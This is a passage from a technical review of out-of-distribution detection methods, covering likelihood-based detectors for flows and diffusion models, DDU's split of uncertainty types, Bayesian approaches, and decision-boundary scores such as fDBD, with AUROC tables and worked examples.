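High values of S indicate OOD inputs. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5 with the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3. Their scores are −1.5 and −0.6, so the house number now counts as the more unusual image. A compressor that needs n bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so S is a likelihood ratio with the compressor as the alternative.

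The table gives the AUROC before and after the correction for two models trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.3% → 95.0% | 8.3% → 92.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.1% → 100% | 0.2% → 100% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% → 93.1% | 59.9% → 87.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% → 71.6% | 64.2% → 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% → 73.6% | 52.6% → 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4% → 61.8% | 50.6% → 51.4% |

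The last row should be 50%, since these images aren't OOD. Glow's figure is higher because Serrà and colleagues compared all the OOD images with CIFAR-10's training images, which the model fits somewhat better than new ones. That difference probably explains some of the 73.6% for CIFAR-100. The correction works very well when OOD images are much simpler than the training data, but it is much less reliable when their complexity is similar.

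### The geometric account and diffusion models

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) combines the idea of small volume with the simplicity of the OOD images. Natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, and simple images vary in fewer still. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which one can move from it while staying in a region of high density.

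They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The ID component has standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third, so it is roughly a flat disc. The OOD component has σ in one direction and ε in the other two, so it is shaped like a needle, and the model gives it only a small share δ of the probability. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle, but the density at its centre is ten times that at the centre of the disc because the needle's volume is 10,000 times smaller.

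This also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. If the OOD images vary in more directions than the training images, they occupy more volume, and a high density would give them so much probability that the model would generate them. The argument doesn't explain why the model puts any density on house numbers. For that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier studies of flows, which found that these models mainly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, and any smooth image has plenty of those.

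Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the cause because a model gives OOD images higher likelihood than even its own samples. This doesn't rule out Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because in the example with a million ID images, the model's own samples also nearly always have lower probability than the OOD images. Both accounts describe a model that assigns almost all of its probability accurately but is badly wrong in a region too small to affect its samples.

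The resulting detector uses two thresholds. It flags an image if the likelihood is low, or if the likelihood is high but the estimated intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow, the estimate is the number of directions in which a small change to z noticeably changes the image.

Kamkari and colleagues also applied the method to diffusion models, which many recent image generators use. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Treating this process as a continuous version of a flow makes it possible to compute log p(x). To estimate the intrinsic dimension, the detector adds a little noise to the image and counts the directions in which the model pushes it back. Those directions lead away from the region of high density, and the number of remaining directions is the estimate.

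The table gives the AUROC and names the training data before the OOD data. The reconstruction method adds noise to an image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: likelihood | 6.3% | 39.1% | 98.7% |
| Flow: ratio to background model | 29.9% | 39.6% | 30.2% |
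| Flow: complexity correction | 83.5% | 47.9% | 77.1% |
| Flow: two thresholds | 93.6% | 65.5% | 98.7% |
| Diffusion: likelihood | 6.4% | 36.0% | 99.6% |
| Diffusion: likelihood ratio | 82.9% | 55.3% | 32.6% |
| Diffusion: reconstruction | 87.6% | 63.0% | 98.4% |
| Diffusion: two thresholds | 94.4% | 64.8% | 99.6% |

The diffusion model tested in 2024 gave images of house numbers higher likelihood than photographs about as consistently as the flow did, so using a different and generally stronger kind of generator had not solved the problem.

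The last column shows a drawback of the older corrections. When the training data are simple, plain likelihood works almost perfectly, and correcting it makes detection worse. A user who doesn't know in advance whether the OOD images will be simpler or more complex than the training data can't tell whether to apply the correction. The detector with two thresholds keeps the good results of plain likelihood when the training data are simple.

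However, its numbers make it look somewhat better than it is. With two thresholds, many pairs produce the same false alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues computed the AUROC from the best pair at each rate. Finding that pair requires the OOD images, which a real user wouldn't have. Some of the competing methods were also at a disadvantage. The diffusion likelihood ratio was adapted from a method designed for another formulation of diffusion models, and the inventors of the reconstruction method had applied it to compressed representations of images, where detection is easier.

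Results for faces vary widely between papers. For the plain likelihood of a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on CelebA was 91.4% for Morningstar and colleagues, 62.1% for Serrà and colleagues and 39.1% for Kamkari and colleagues. The papers used different models and may also have prepared the images differently. Kamkari and colleagues used a simplified, cropped version of the faces, and cropping and resizing change how smooth an image is. If that explains much of the gap, whether a face is classed as unfamiliar depends partly on how the image was resized.

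A normalized autoencoder got the best result on their version of the faces, 88.7%. This model is designed for OOD detection and generates lower-quality images as a result.

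## Separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones

A digit classifier can give the same evenly spread probabilities to a scrawl that might be a 4 or a 9 and to a picture of a shirt. Two labels fit the scrawl, which comes from the training distribution, while the shirt comes from outside it and fits no label. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline flags both inputs without distinguishing them. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) separates the two cases by using both a classifier's probabilities and a density fitted to its features.

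### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Doubt about an ambiguous input is called aleatoric uncertainty, and doubt that comes from a lack of training data is called epistemic uncertainty. As Mukhoti and colleagues define them, epistemic uncertainty at an input x is high when the training data contains nothing like x, and it falls if the model is retrained with x included. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when several labels are plausible for x, and more data does not reduce it.

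They add that aleatoric uncertainty only makes sense for in-distribution inputs. If the training distribution never produces x, then p(y|x) = p(x, y)/p(x) is zero divided by zero. A digit classifier still computes probabilities for a shirt, but there is no true distribution of digit labels for them to match.

Lust and Condurache use the terms differently. They define aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty about the available training sample, so a gap in the training data could count as aleatoric for them and epistemic for Mukhoti and colleagues. They also doubt that the distinction is workable, because it is often unclear which kind of uncertainty caused a mistake.

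### Digits, ambiguous digits and clothes

Standard image datasets contain few ambiguous images, so Mukhoti and colleagues made some. They encoded two different MNIST digits with a variational autoencoder, mixed the codes and decoded the mixture into a new image. Each image received several labels, sampled from the class probabilities of an ensemble of digit classifiers. The resulting training set, Dirty-MNIST, contains 60,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones.

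They trained three networks on it: LeNet, a small early design; VGG-16, a deeper one; and ResNet-18 with a constraint on its features. They ran the networks on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and computed two scores. The first is the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x), which is highest when the probabilities are equal. The second is the density of the features under one Gaussian per class. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they fitted a separate covariance matrix for each class and added up the densities of all the classes.

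The supplement to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* gives the AUROC for separating clothing from all the digits:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with constraint | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Entropy separates clear digits from ambiguous ones, but the entropies of clothing overlap heavily with those of ambiguous digits. Half the digits are ambiguous, so the 83.0% AUROC is an average over the two halves. If entropy separated clothing perfectly from the clear digits, its AUROC against the ambiguous ones would be only 66%. The density of the constrained network separates clothing from both kinds of digit, but it doesn't separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, because the ambiguous digits were in the training data and their features are therefore not rare.

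The test is easy for the density because clothing looks very unlike digits. Mukhoti and colleagues also say that VGG-16's density cannot separate the two datasets. That is too harsh, because it still did better than entropy.

### Why the method uses two scores

The Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) method checks the input's density first. If the density is low, DDU treats the input as OOD and ignores the class probabilities. If the density is high, DDU uses the entropy of those probabilities to judge whether the input is ambiguous. Fitting either score requires no OOD images.

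A single distance score would not separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. An ambiguous digit can have features halfway between two class centres, which puts it far from both, like an unfamiliar image.

Both scores could instead come from the Gaussians, since Bayes' rule turns their densities into class probabilities. But the Gaussians are fitted to where the features lie, while cross-entropy training fits the softmax's class probabilities directly, and the best solution for one aim is generally not the best for the other. On CIFAR-10, the two were almost equally accurate (95.9% for the Gaussians and 96.0% for the softmax), but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.1 percentage points for the Gaussians and 2.2 for the softmax.

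Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, combine the same two kinds of score differently, flagging an input if its entropy is high or its density is low. In a two-dimensional example with two crescent-shaped classes, the Mahalanobis distance detected only the OOD cluster far from the data, while the maximum softmax probability detected only points near the decision boundary. Together they detected 62.7% of the OOD points, and adding two more scores raised this to 99.5%.

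Their results on photographs were less consistent. The OOD images were of seas, roads, bees and butterflies, which resemble some CIFAR-10 classes. With one residual network, the combined detector caught 51.1% of them, compared with 38.2% for the baseline. With another architecture, it caught 32.1%, slightly fewer than the baseline's 34.1%. The rule is reasonable when nearly every ID input has a clear label, but on Dirty-MNIST it would flag ambiguous digits along with the clothing.

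### Keeping different images apart in feature space

Classifier training doesn't reward a network for preserving differences that are irrelevant to the classes, so a shirt may end up with the same features, and the same density, as a digit. This is known as feature collapse. To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues aim for a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

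Here f(x) is the feature vector of x, d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The left side keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the right side prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. With K_L = 0.5 and K_U = 2, two images at distance 10 must have features between 5 and 20 apart.

Residual connections and spectral normalisation help a network roughly preserve the distances between inputs. A residual layer computes x + g(x), so it adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer's weights can stretch the difference between two inputs. If g multiplies distances by at most c, the whole layer multiplies them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.1, ten such layers multiply distances by a factor between 0.35 and 2.6. Without the residual connection, a layer could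 shrink a distance to zero.

In practice, this does not guarantee the constraint. In the Dirty-MNIST experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit for each convolution to 3, which is too high for the argument to give a positive lower bound. The constraint also can't hold for all inputs, because a digit image has 784 pixels, a standard ResNet-18 has 512 features, and any continuous function from 784 dimensions to 512 gives some different inputs the same output. At best, it can hold roughly for the images that matter.

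The benefit of spectral normalisation varied between networks. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD inputs, it raised the density's AUROC from 96.1% to 97.9%, but for VGG-16, which has no residual connections, only from 89.3% to 89.6%. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the residual connections matter more than the normalisation. This is plausible, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

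### What a Bayesian network estimates

Bayesian neural networks are another way to measure epistemic uncertainty. Instead of a single setting of the weights ω, they use a posterior distribution p(ω|D), which describes how plausible each setting is given the training data. The prediction is an average over this distribution:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, ω) p(ω|D) dω

This formula gives a probability of labels, although it looks much like the one for the input density p(x|D) and also conditions on D. The posterior is proportional to p(ω) times the product of p(y_i|x_i, ω) over the training examples, and none of these factors describes how probable an input is.

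For a large network, the integral has to be approximated. Dropout sampling runs the same network several times with different units switched off at random. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different starting weights. Both are slower than running a single network once. In a test where networks labelled every pixel of an image, Mukhoti and colleagues measured 1,577 milliseconds per image for five dropout samples, 876 for an ensemble of three networks and 264 for DDU.

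### Mutual information

An ensemble's average prediction can be uncertain because its members are all unsure, or because they are confident in different labels. Mutual information measures the second case. It is the amount by which the entropy of the label would fall, on average, if one learned which member was right. For M members with predictions p_m and average prediction p̄, this is

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

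where H is entropy. Writing out the entropies gives

I = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log(p_m(y) / p̄(y))

This is the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean, so it is never negative and is zero only if all the predictions are the same. Rearranging the first equation splits the entropy of the average prediction into an epistemic part, I, and an aleatoric part, the members' average entropy. The table gives values in nats for three cases with two members and two classes.

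| Predictions of the two members | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The entropy of the average is the same in the first two rows, but mutual information distinguishes disagreement between members from uncertainty they share. Both scores are low in the third row, so neither will detect an input far from the training data if the members happen to extrapolate in the same way.

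The first two rows also show why the entropy of a single network is unreliable for this purpose. Both members in the first row have lower entropy than those in the second, even though the first input has higher epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if the entropy of the average prediction is the same for two inputs, at least one member must give lower entropy to the input with more mutual information.

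Separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones matters in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which images a person should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A model that chose images by softmax entropy kept picking ambiguous digits, and its accuracy peaked at about 50%. A model that chose by DDU's density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images. An ensemble also did much better when it chose by mutual information than by the entropy of its average prediction.

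On standard OOD benchmarks, which contain few ambiguous images, the two ensemble scores perform similarly. The table gives the AUROC, with the training data named before the OOD data. ImageNet-O contains photographs of unfamiliar objects, and each photograph was chosen because a classifier was confident about it. The ensembles had five members, or three for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | ImageNet, ImageNet-O |
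|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 94.4% | 89.4% | 77.4% | 51.4% |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 97.7% | 92.1% | 79.5% | 60.3% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 97.2% | 91.3% | 77.0% | 62.4% |
| DDU, feature density | 97.9% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 71.3% |

DDU matches the ensembles on CIFAR-10 and beats them on the other two training sets, while needing only a single network. On ImageNet, DDU leads in both versions of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, but by very different margins, so those figures warrant some caution. The 2021 version reported 59.4% for DDU and 55.5% for mutual information, with the same classification accuracies.

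### Whether Bayesian methods reach distant inputs

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) argue in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that Bayesian methods can correct the overconfidence of ReLU networks as inputs move away from the data in a straight line. They analyse Gaussian distributions over the weights and conclude that even an approximation that needs little compute, such as one applied only to the last layer, is enough.

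In the one-dimensional example with classes at −2 and 2, such a correction keeps the classifier's confidence from approaching 1 far from the data, but still leaves it high. The probability of the right-hand class is 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), with w = 4. Suppose a small training set leaves w uncertain, with a normal posterior that has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Far to the right, a classifier with positive w gives the right-hand class a probability of almost 1, and one with negative w gives it almost 0. The average therefore approaches the probability that w is positive, which is 0.977.

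| Input x | Probability with w = 4 | Averaged probability | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.966 | 0.09 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.977 | 0.10 |

Averaging keeps the confidence below 1, but confidence is still higher at x = 10 than at the centre of the class, so a confidence detector would rank the two inputs in the wrong order. Mutual information ranks them correctly, but by a small margin that a small ensemble would usually not detect. If five classifiers are drawn from this posterior, there is an 89% chance that w is positive in all of them, in which case they will nearly always agree at x = 10. More training data makes the problem worse by narrowing the posterior. With a standard deviation of 1, the confidence approaches 0.99997.

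Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, dispute that Bayesian networks are inherently suited to the task. One reason for doubt is that uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior, the assumptions built into a model before training. The table compares two exact Bayesian models that predict a number and were trained only at x = −2 and x = 2, with a noise variance of 1. One is a straight line through the origin, whose slope has a prior variance of 1. The other is a Gaussian process in which the prior correlation between outputs at x and x′ is e^(−(x − x′)²/2), so it is strong only for nearby inputs. The values are the standard deviations of each model's predictions, excluding the noise.

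| Input x | Straight line | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 1.00 |

Both models' predictions are more uncertain at x = 10 than at the training points. But the straight-line model's prediction has no uncertainty at x = 0, where there are no data, because the prior fixes the answer there. The Gaussian process's uncertainty is high wherever data are missing, which is also where a density estimate would be low. Inference is exact for both models, so a better approximation of the posterior would not help the straight-line model. A neural network's prior depends on its architecture and the distribution assumed for its weights, and there is no general reason to expect that prior to make uncertainty rise as the density of the data falls.

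Mukhoti and colleagues found a similar failure in a three-member deep ensemble trained on two crescent-shaped classes. The entropy of its average prediction was high only along the decision boundary, because the task was so simple that all the members generalised in the same way. DDU's density was high near the training data and low elsewhere.

More recent evidence favours Bayesian methods when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared five Bayesian scores with four scores from ordinary networks, using at most 5,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The Bayesian scores did better than their ordinary counterparts. Averaging should help most here, because a small training set leaves many settings of the weights plausible. The result may not apply to networks trained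 on millions of images.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) takes another approach, training networks to assign belief to sets of classes as well as to single ones. If a network assigns 0.5 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.3 to "cat or dog", the probability of a cat lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and the width of that range measures epistemic uncertainty. Manchingal reports better OOD detection than with traditional methods, but notes that methods are hard to compare because they measure uncertainty differently. The range describes the label's probability given the input, so it can detect an unfamiliar input only if the network has learned to produce wider ranges for such inputs.

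## How far unfamiliar images lie from the decision boundary

Lust and Condurache place OOD inputs far from the decision boundary. In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2024) measured this distance for real images and found nearly the opposite. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, images of house numbers from SVHN tend to lie closer to the decision boundaries than CIFAR-10's own photographs.

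### Measuring the distance

The last layer of a classifier computes the logit of class k from the features h as w_k·h + b_k, where w_k is a vector of weights and b_k is a constant. If the classifier predicts class m, its lead over class k is

(w_m − w_k)·h + b_m − b_k

The two classes tie where the lead is zero, which is a flat surface in feature space. Moving h straight towards that surface reduces the lead by ‖w_m − w_k‖ per unit of distance, so the distance from h to the surface is

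D_k(h) = |(w_m − w_k)·h + b_m − b_k| / ‖w_m − w_k‖

For example, if w_m − w_k = (3, 4), the constants are equal and h = (2, 1), then the lead is 10 and the distance is 10/5 = 2.

With more than two classes, a third class may score higher than both m and k at the nearest point of the surface, in which case h has to move further before the classifier predicts k. The formula therefore gives a lower limit on the distance in general, though it is exact for the nearest boundary. Liu and Qin compared it with a search for the smallest change that makes the classifier predict k, and the results differed by less than 1.5%. The search took about a second per image and class, while the formula added no measurable time.

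For each image, they averaged D_k over all the classes the network had not predicted. The averages were generally larger for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN, with some overlap. They found the same tendency with a different architecture and with a network trained on ImageNet.

### Boundary, training data and pixels

Distance to the boundary is a different quantity from distance to the training data. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) lists closeness to a boundary and a shortage of nearby training data as separate threats to a classifier. Suppose a two-class network has two features, h₁ and h₂, and its boundary is the line h₁ = 0. Most of the training images belong to the class on the right of this line, so the mean of the training features is (5, 1).

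| Feature vector | Distance to boundary | Distance to training mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (1, 4) | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| (9, 4) | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| (50, 1) | 50 | 45 | 1.1 |

The vector (1, 4) is close to the boundary but far from the mean. The vector (9, 4) is just as far from the mean, but further from the boundary than the mean is. We therefore can't infer one distance from the other.

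Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN's pixels vary less than CIFAR-10's, so in pixel space a house number is typically a little closer to the average CIFAR-10 image than a CIFAR-10 photograph is. The network can stretch or shrink these distances when it computes the features, and Liu and Qin's result applies only to the features. The theorem about ReLU networks concerns inputs that move away without limit, so it does not conflict with a measurement on ordinary images.

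### Dividing by the distance from the mean

Liu and Qin also grouped the images by how far their features lay from the mean of the training features. In both datasets, images further from the mean were further from the boundaries. A house number far from the mean could therefore be as far from the boundaries as a photograph close to the mean. Within each group, the two datasets were easier to separate.

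Their detector, fDBD, makes this comparison by dividing the average boundary distance by the distance from the mean. With K classes and training mean μ, the score is

(1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k≠m} D_k(h) / ‖h − μ‖

The detector classifies images with low scores as OOD. It has no settings to tune and needs no OOD images. The ratio column in the table above gives this score. The point (5, 2) has the highest score, while (50, 1) is farthest from the boundary. But (50, 1) still scores much higher than (1, 4), so a detector that flags (1, 4) could easily accept (50, 1).

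The division also adds information that the boundary distance leaves out, making fDBD partly a measure of distance from the training data. With ten classes, the differences between the weight vectors span at most nine directions, while a standard ResNet-18 has 512 features. A shift in any of the remaining directions changes none of the boundary distances, just as changing h₂ has no effect in the example, but it does change the distance from the mean. A large shift therefore lowers the score.

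The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each averaged over four OOD datasets. The first number in each pair is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images, and the second is the AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, average | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.5% / 91.3% | 60.8% / 90.1% | 67.0% / 82.0% |
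| Energy | 54.0% / 91.3% | 44.9% / 91.8% | 58.4% / 86.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 16.8% / 95.7% | 36.4% / 87.0% | 87.4% / 55.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 27.9% / 95.5% | 33.7% / 94.2% | 54.0% / 85.0% |
| fDBD | 22.6% / 96.1% | 31.1% / 94.2% | 51.2% / 89.3% |

fDBD is clearly better than the two scores that use only the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10 it is about level with nearest neighbours, and the Mahalanobis detector misses fewer house numbers. The lead over energy on ImageNet also disappears when both detectors use Scale, a method that rescales each feature vector before scoring. Energy then reaches an AUROC of 95.7% and fDBD 95.6%.

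Liu and Qin also tested the two parts of the score separately on ImageNet. These are the AUROCs, with two detectors from the previous table for comparison:

| Score | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | SUN (scenes) | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance only | 90.5% | 85.6% | 83.1% | 86.8% |
| Distance from the mean only | 47.8% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 41.9% |
| fDBD | 93.7% | 87.0% | 84.3% | 92.1% |
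| Nearest neighbours | 86.5% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 97.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 52.7% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 85.0% |

The first row is the best evidence on where unfamiliar images lie. If we draw one ID photograph and one OOD photograph at random, the ID photograph's distance from the boundaries, averaged over the classes, is larger between 83% and 91% of the time. An OOD image may still be far enough from every boundary for the network to be confident, because these figures only compare distances.

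Dividing by the distance from the mean helped on all four datasets, but it is not guaranteed to help every time. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that when a score changes, the gain in AUROC is the share of ID–OOD pairs whose order the change corrects minus the share whose order it makes wrong. The division corrects the order of (5, 2) and (9, 4) if the first is an ID image and the second is OOD, but makes it wrong if the labels are swapped. Wang and Xiao prove that any change that reverses the order of some pair makes detection worse for some choice of ID and OOD distributions.

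They also tested a method that pulls features towards the regions of known classes before scoring them. One version improved detection on validation data but worsened it on the target benchmarks. Pulling every feature towards a known class can raise the scores of OOD images more than those of ID images.

### The familiarity hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) suggests why unfamiliar images might lie closer to the decision boundaries. It proposes that detectors based on logits work mainly because familiar features are absent, and that the presence of novel features matters little. On this account, an object from a new class activates fewer of the network's features, so its highest logit is lower. Pearce and colleagues explain the softmax baseline in a similar way.

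In one experiment with a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, an image from those classes had about ten features with an activation above 1, while an image from the other four had about six.

They then tested whether the missing activations came from the object or the background. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, blurred the object in each photograph and recorded which features changed. In the unfamiliar photograph with the lowest top logit, features that depend on the object lowered that logit by about 7.5 compared with familiar photographs. About 6.2 of this came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit. Across all 857 unfamiliar photographs, the same type of feature accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

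An image with a low top logit can still be far from a decision boundary if its other logits are much lower. But Dietterich and Guyer report that the weights for each feature add up to almost zero over the classes in their network. If the constants do too, the logits of any image add up to almost zero. With ten classes and a top logit of 9, the other nine logits then average about −1, so the top logit leads them by about 10 on average. If the top logit is only 0.9, the average lead is about 1. The top logit is thus roughly proportional to the average lead, and if all the ‖w_m − w_k‖ are equal, ranking images by top logit is nearly the same as ranking them by average boundary distance.

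Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions:

- The top logit should detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis distance, which also counts features irrelevant to the predicted class. The AUROCs were 88% and 60% on CIFAR-10, and 73% and 52% on the hardest ImageNet test.
- Hiding a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 67% to 54%.
- Training on more classes should give the network more useful features. Adding 80 classes to a network that had to recognise ten raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%.

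The blurred-object result is the most direct support, since blurring removes familiar features without adding a new object. The comparison with the Mahalanobis distance is weaker evidence, because that detector also fails when a shared Gaussian fits the features badly, regardless of why the top logit succeeds.

The hypothesis also implies that the detector will fail on some images. Dietterich and Guyer point out that a photograph with both a familiar and a novel object can activate all the familiar features, so its top logit stays high and the detector misses the novel object.

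### The length of the feature vector

An image that activates fewer features usually has a shorter feature vector. *T2FNorm* (2023) describes this as the general pattern for OOD images. If the constants b_k are equal, halving a feature vector halves its distance to every boundary, and a vector of zeros lies on all of them.

The pattern has exceptions. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the size of a network's activations as its detection score, but acknowledges that unrecognisable or adversarial images can also activate a network strongly.

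A short feature vector can still be far from the training mean. ReLU features are never negative, so their mean lies away from zero, and a vector shorter than the mean can be as far from it as a longer one. This would explain why distance from the mean was nearly useless in Liu and Qin's test even though OOD images tend to have short vectors. Dietterich and Guyer describe novel images as lying near the centre of feature space, but they rely largely on two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances in several hundred dimensions.

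Müller and Hein give an extreme example of a density and the boundary distance disagreeing. They shortened the feature vectors that a large transformer produced for OOD images. The Mahalanobis detector accepted all of the vectors at half their original length, and still did when they were reduced to zero. If the classes have equal constants, a vector of zeros gives every class the same score, so it lies on the decision boundary and a boundary detector would flag it.

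The length and direction of a feature vector also carry some of the same information. Cook and colleagues divided each feature vector by its length before fitting a normalizing flow, which substantially improved detection of far OOD images. Images with longer original vectors still tended to get higher densities, although the flow was not given the lengths.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

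In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant. This constant is the prediction that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, it is the class proportions in the training data, such as 10% for each of ten equally common classes.

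They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on altered or unusual inputs, such as blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by new customers. To measure how much a test set had shifted, they trained a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily this model could tell the two apart, the closer the network's predictions generally were to the constant.

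Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number together with a variance. As inputs became less familiar, the predicted variance rose towards the high value that a model should predict when it has no information about its input. This rules out the explanation that the network's outputs shrink to zero.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. The weights there respond mainly to a few directions, and the training features lie largely along them. OOD features align less with those directions, so their signal weakens from layer to layer and the constants added at each layer increasingly determine the output. When the researchers computed the output from these constants alone, it was close to the best constant prediction.

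They also proved a version of this for simplified ReLU networks with inputs of limited size. The proof shows that outputs are small when features miss a narrow set of directions. It doesn't show that the features of natural OOD images miss them, which is a hypothesis the experiments support.

When classes are equally common, the constant prediction gives them all the same probability, so drifting towards it means moving towards the point where the decision boundaries meet. But if 90% of the training images belong to one of two classes, the constant prediction is 90% confidence in that class, which puts its logit 2.2 above the other's. An unfamiliar image would then drift towards a point away from the boundary. The evidence also comes mostly from images of familiar classes that look different from the training images, and entirely new classes might behave differently.

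Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions moved away from the constant. Adversarial digits had larger features than ordinary ones, and the predictions for them were further from the constant. When they tested a network that estimates age from a face, its predictions drifted towards the constant if they blurred the image but away from it if they added speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, and they suggest that it may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

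The drift can be useful if the constant prediction is safe. Suppose a correct label scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 points and declining to answer scores 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label scores −3.5 on average, so a network trained to predict these rewards should drift towards declining. In the experiments it declined more often as the inputs became stranger, while an ordinary classifier, trained without the option to decline, kept answering.

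### Recent evidence for and against

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* indirectly supports the view that OOD images lie near the boundary. In it, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a network's loss curves as its weights change. For CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was 203 on ID images, 1,228 on near OOD images and 3,417 on far OOD images. For ImageNet, the figures were 702, 1,171 and 1,972.

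Their detector uses the curvature of log Σ e^(f_k), where f_k is the logit of class k. With respect to the logits, the total curvature is 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the probability of class k. This is 0.5 for two tied classes and 0.02 when one class has a probability of 0.99, so curvature tends to be lower farther from the boundary. The curvature with respect to the weights also depends on the features, so it can't be converted directly into a distance. For ImageNet, the ordering of near and far datasets is also partly circular, because the benchmark sorts OOD datasets by how hard they are to detect.

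*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the decision boundary to create OOD images for training. The method selects the ID features that need the fewest small steps to cross a decision boundary, pushes them slightly past it, and turns the results into images with a diffusion model. An earlier method, DreamOOD, took features from regions of low estimated density. With CIFAR-100 as training data, images made near the boundary raised the average AUROC from 90.2% to 97.4%. With 100 ImageNet classes, it rose only from 92.0% to 92.4%. The results suggest that images near the boundary can be good training examples, but they don't establish that natural OOD images lie there.

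New classes that closely resemble known ones are the clearest exception. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to confidently mistake such classes for familiar ones. A bird of an unknown species can have all the features of a known one, and the familiarity hypothesis then predicts a high logit and a large distance from the boundary. A density fitted to the same features would often fail too, because the bird's features would be close to those of the training data.

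### When a density adds information

Suppose two equally common classes have a single feature, with normal distributions centred at −5 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Feature | Distance to boundary | Density |
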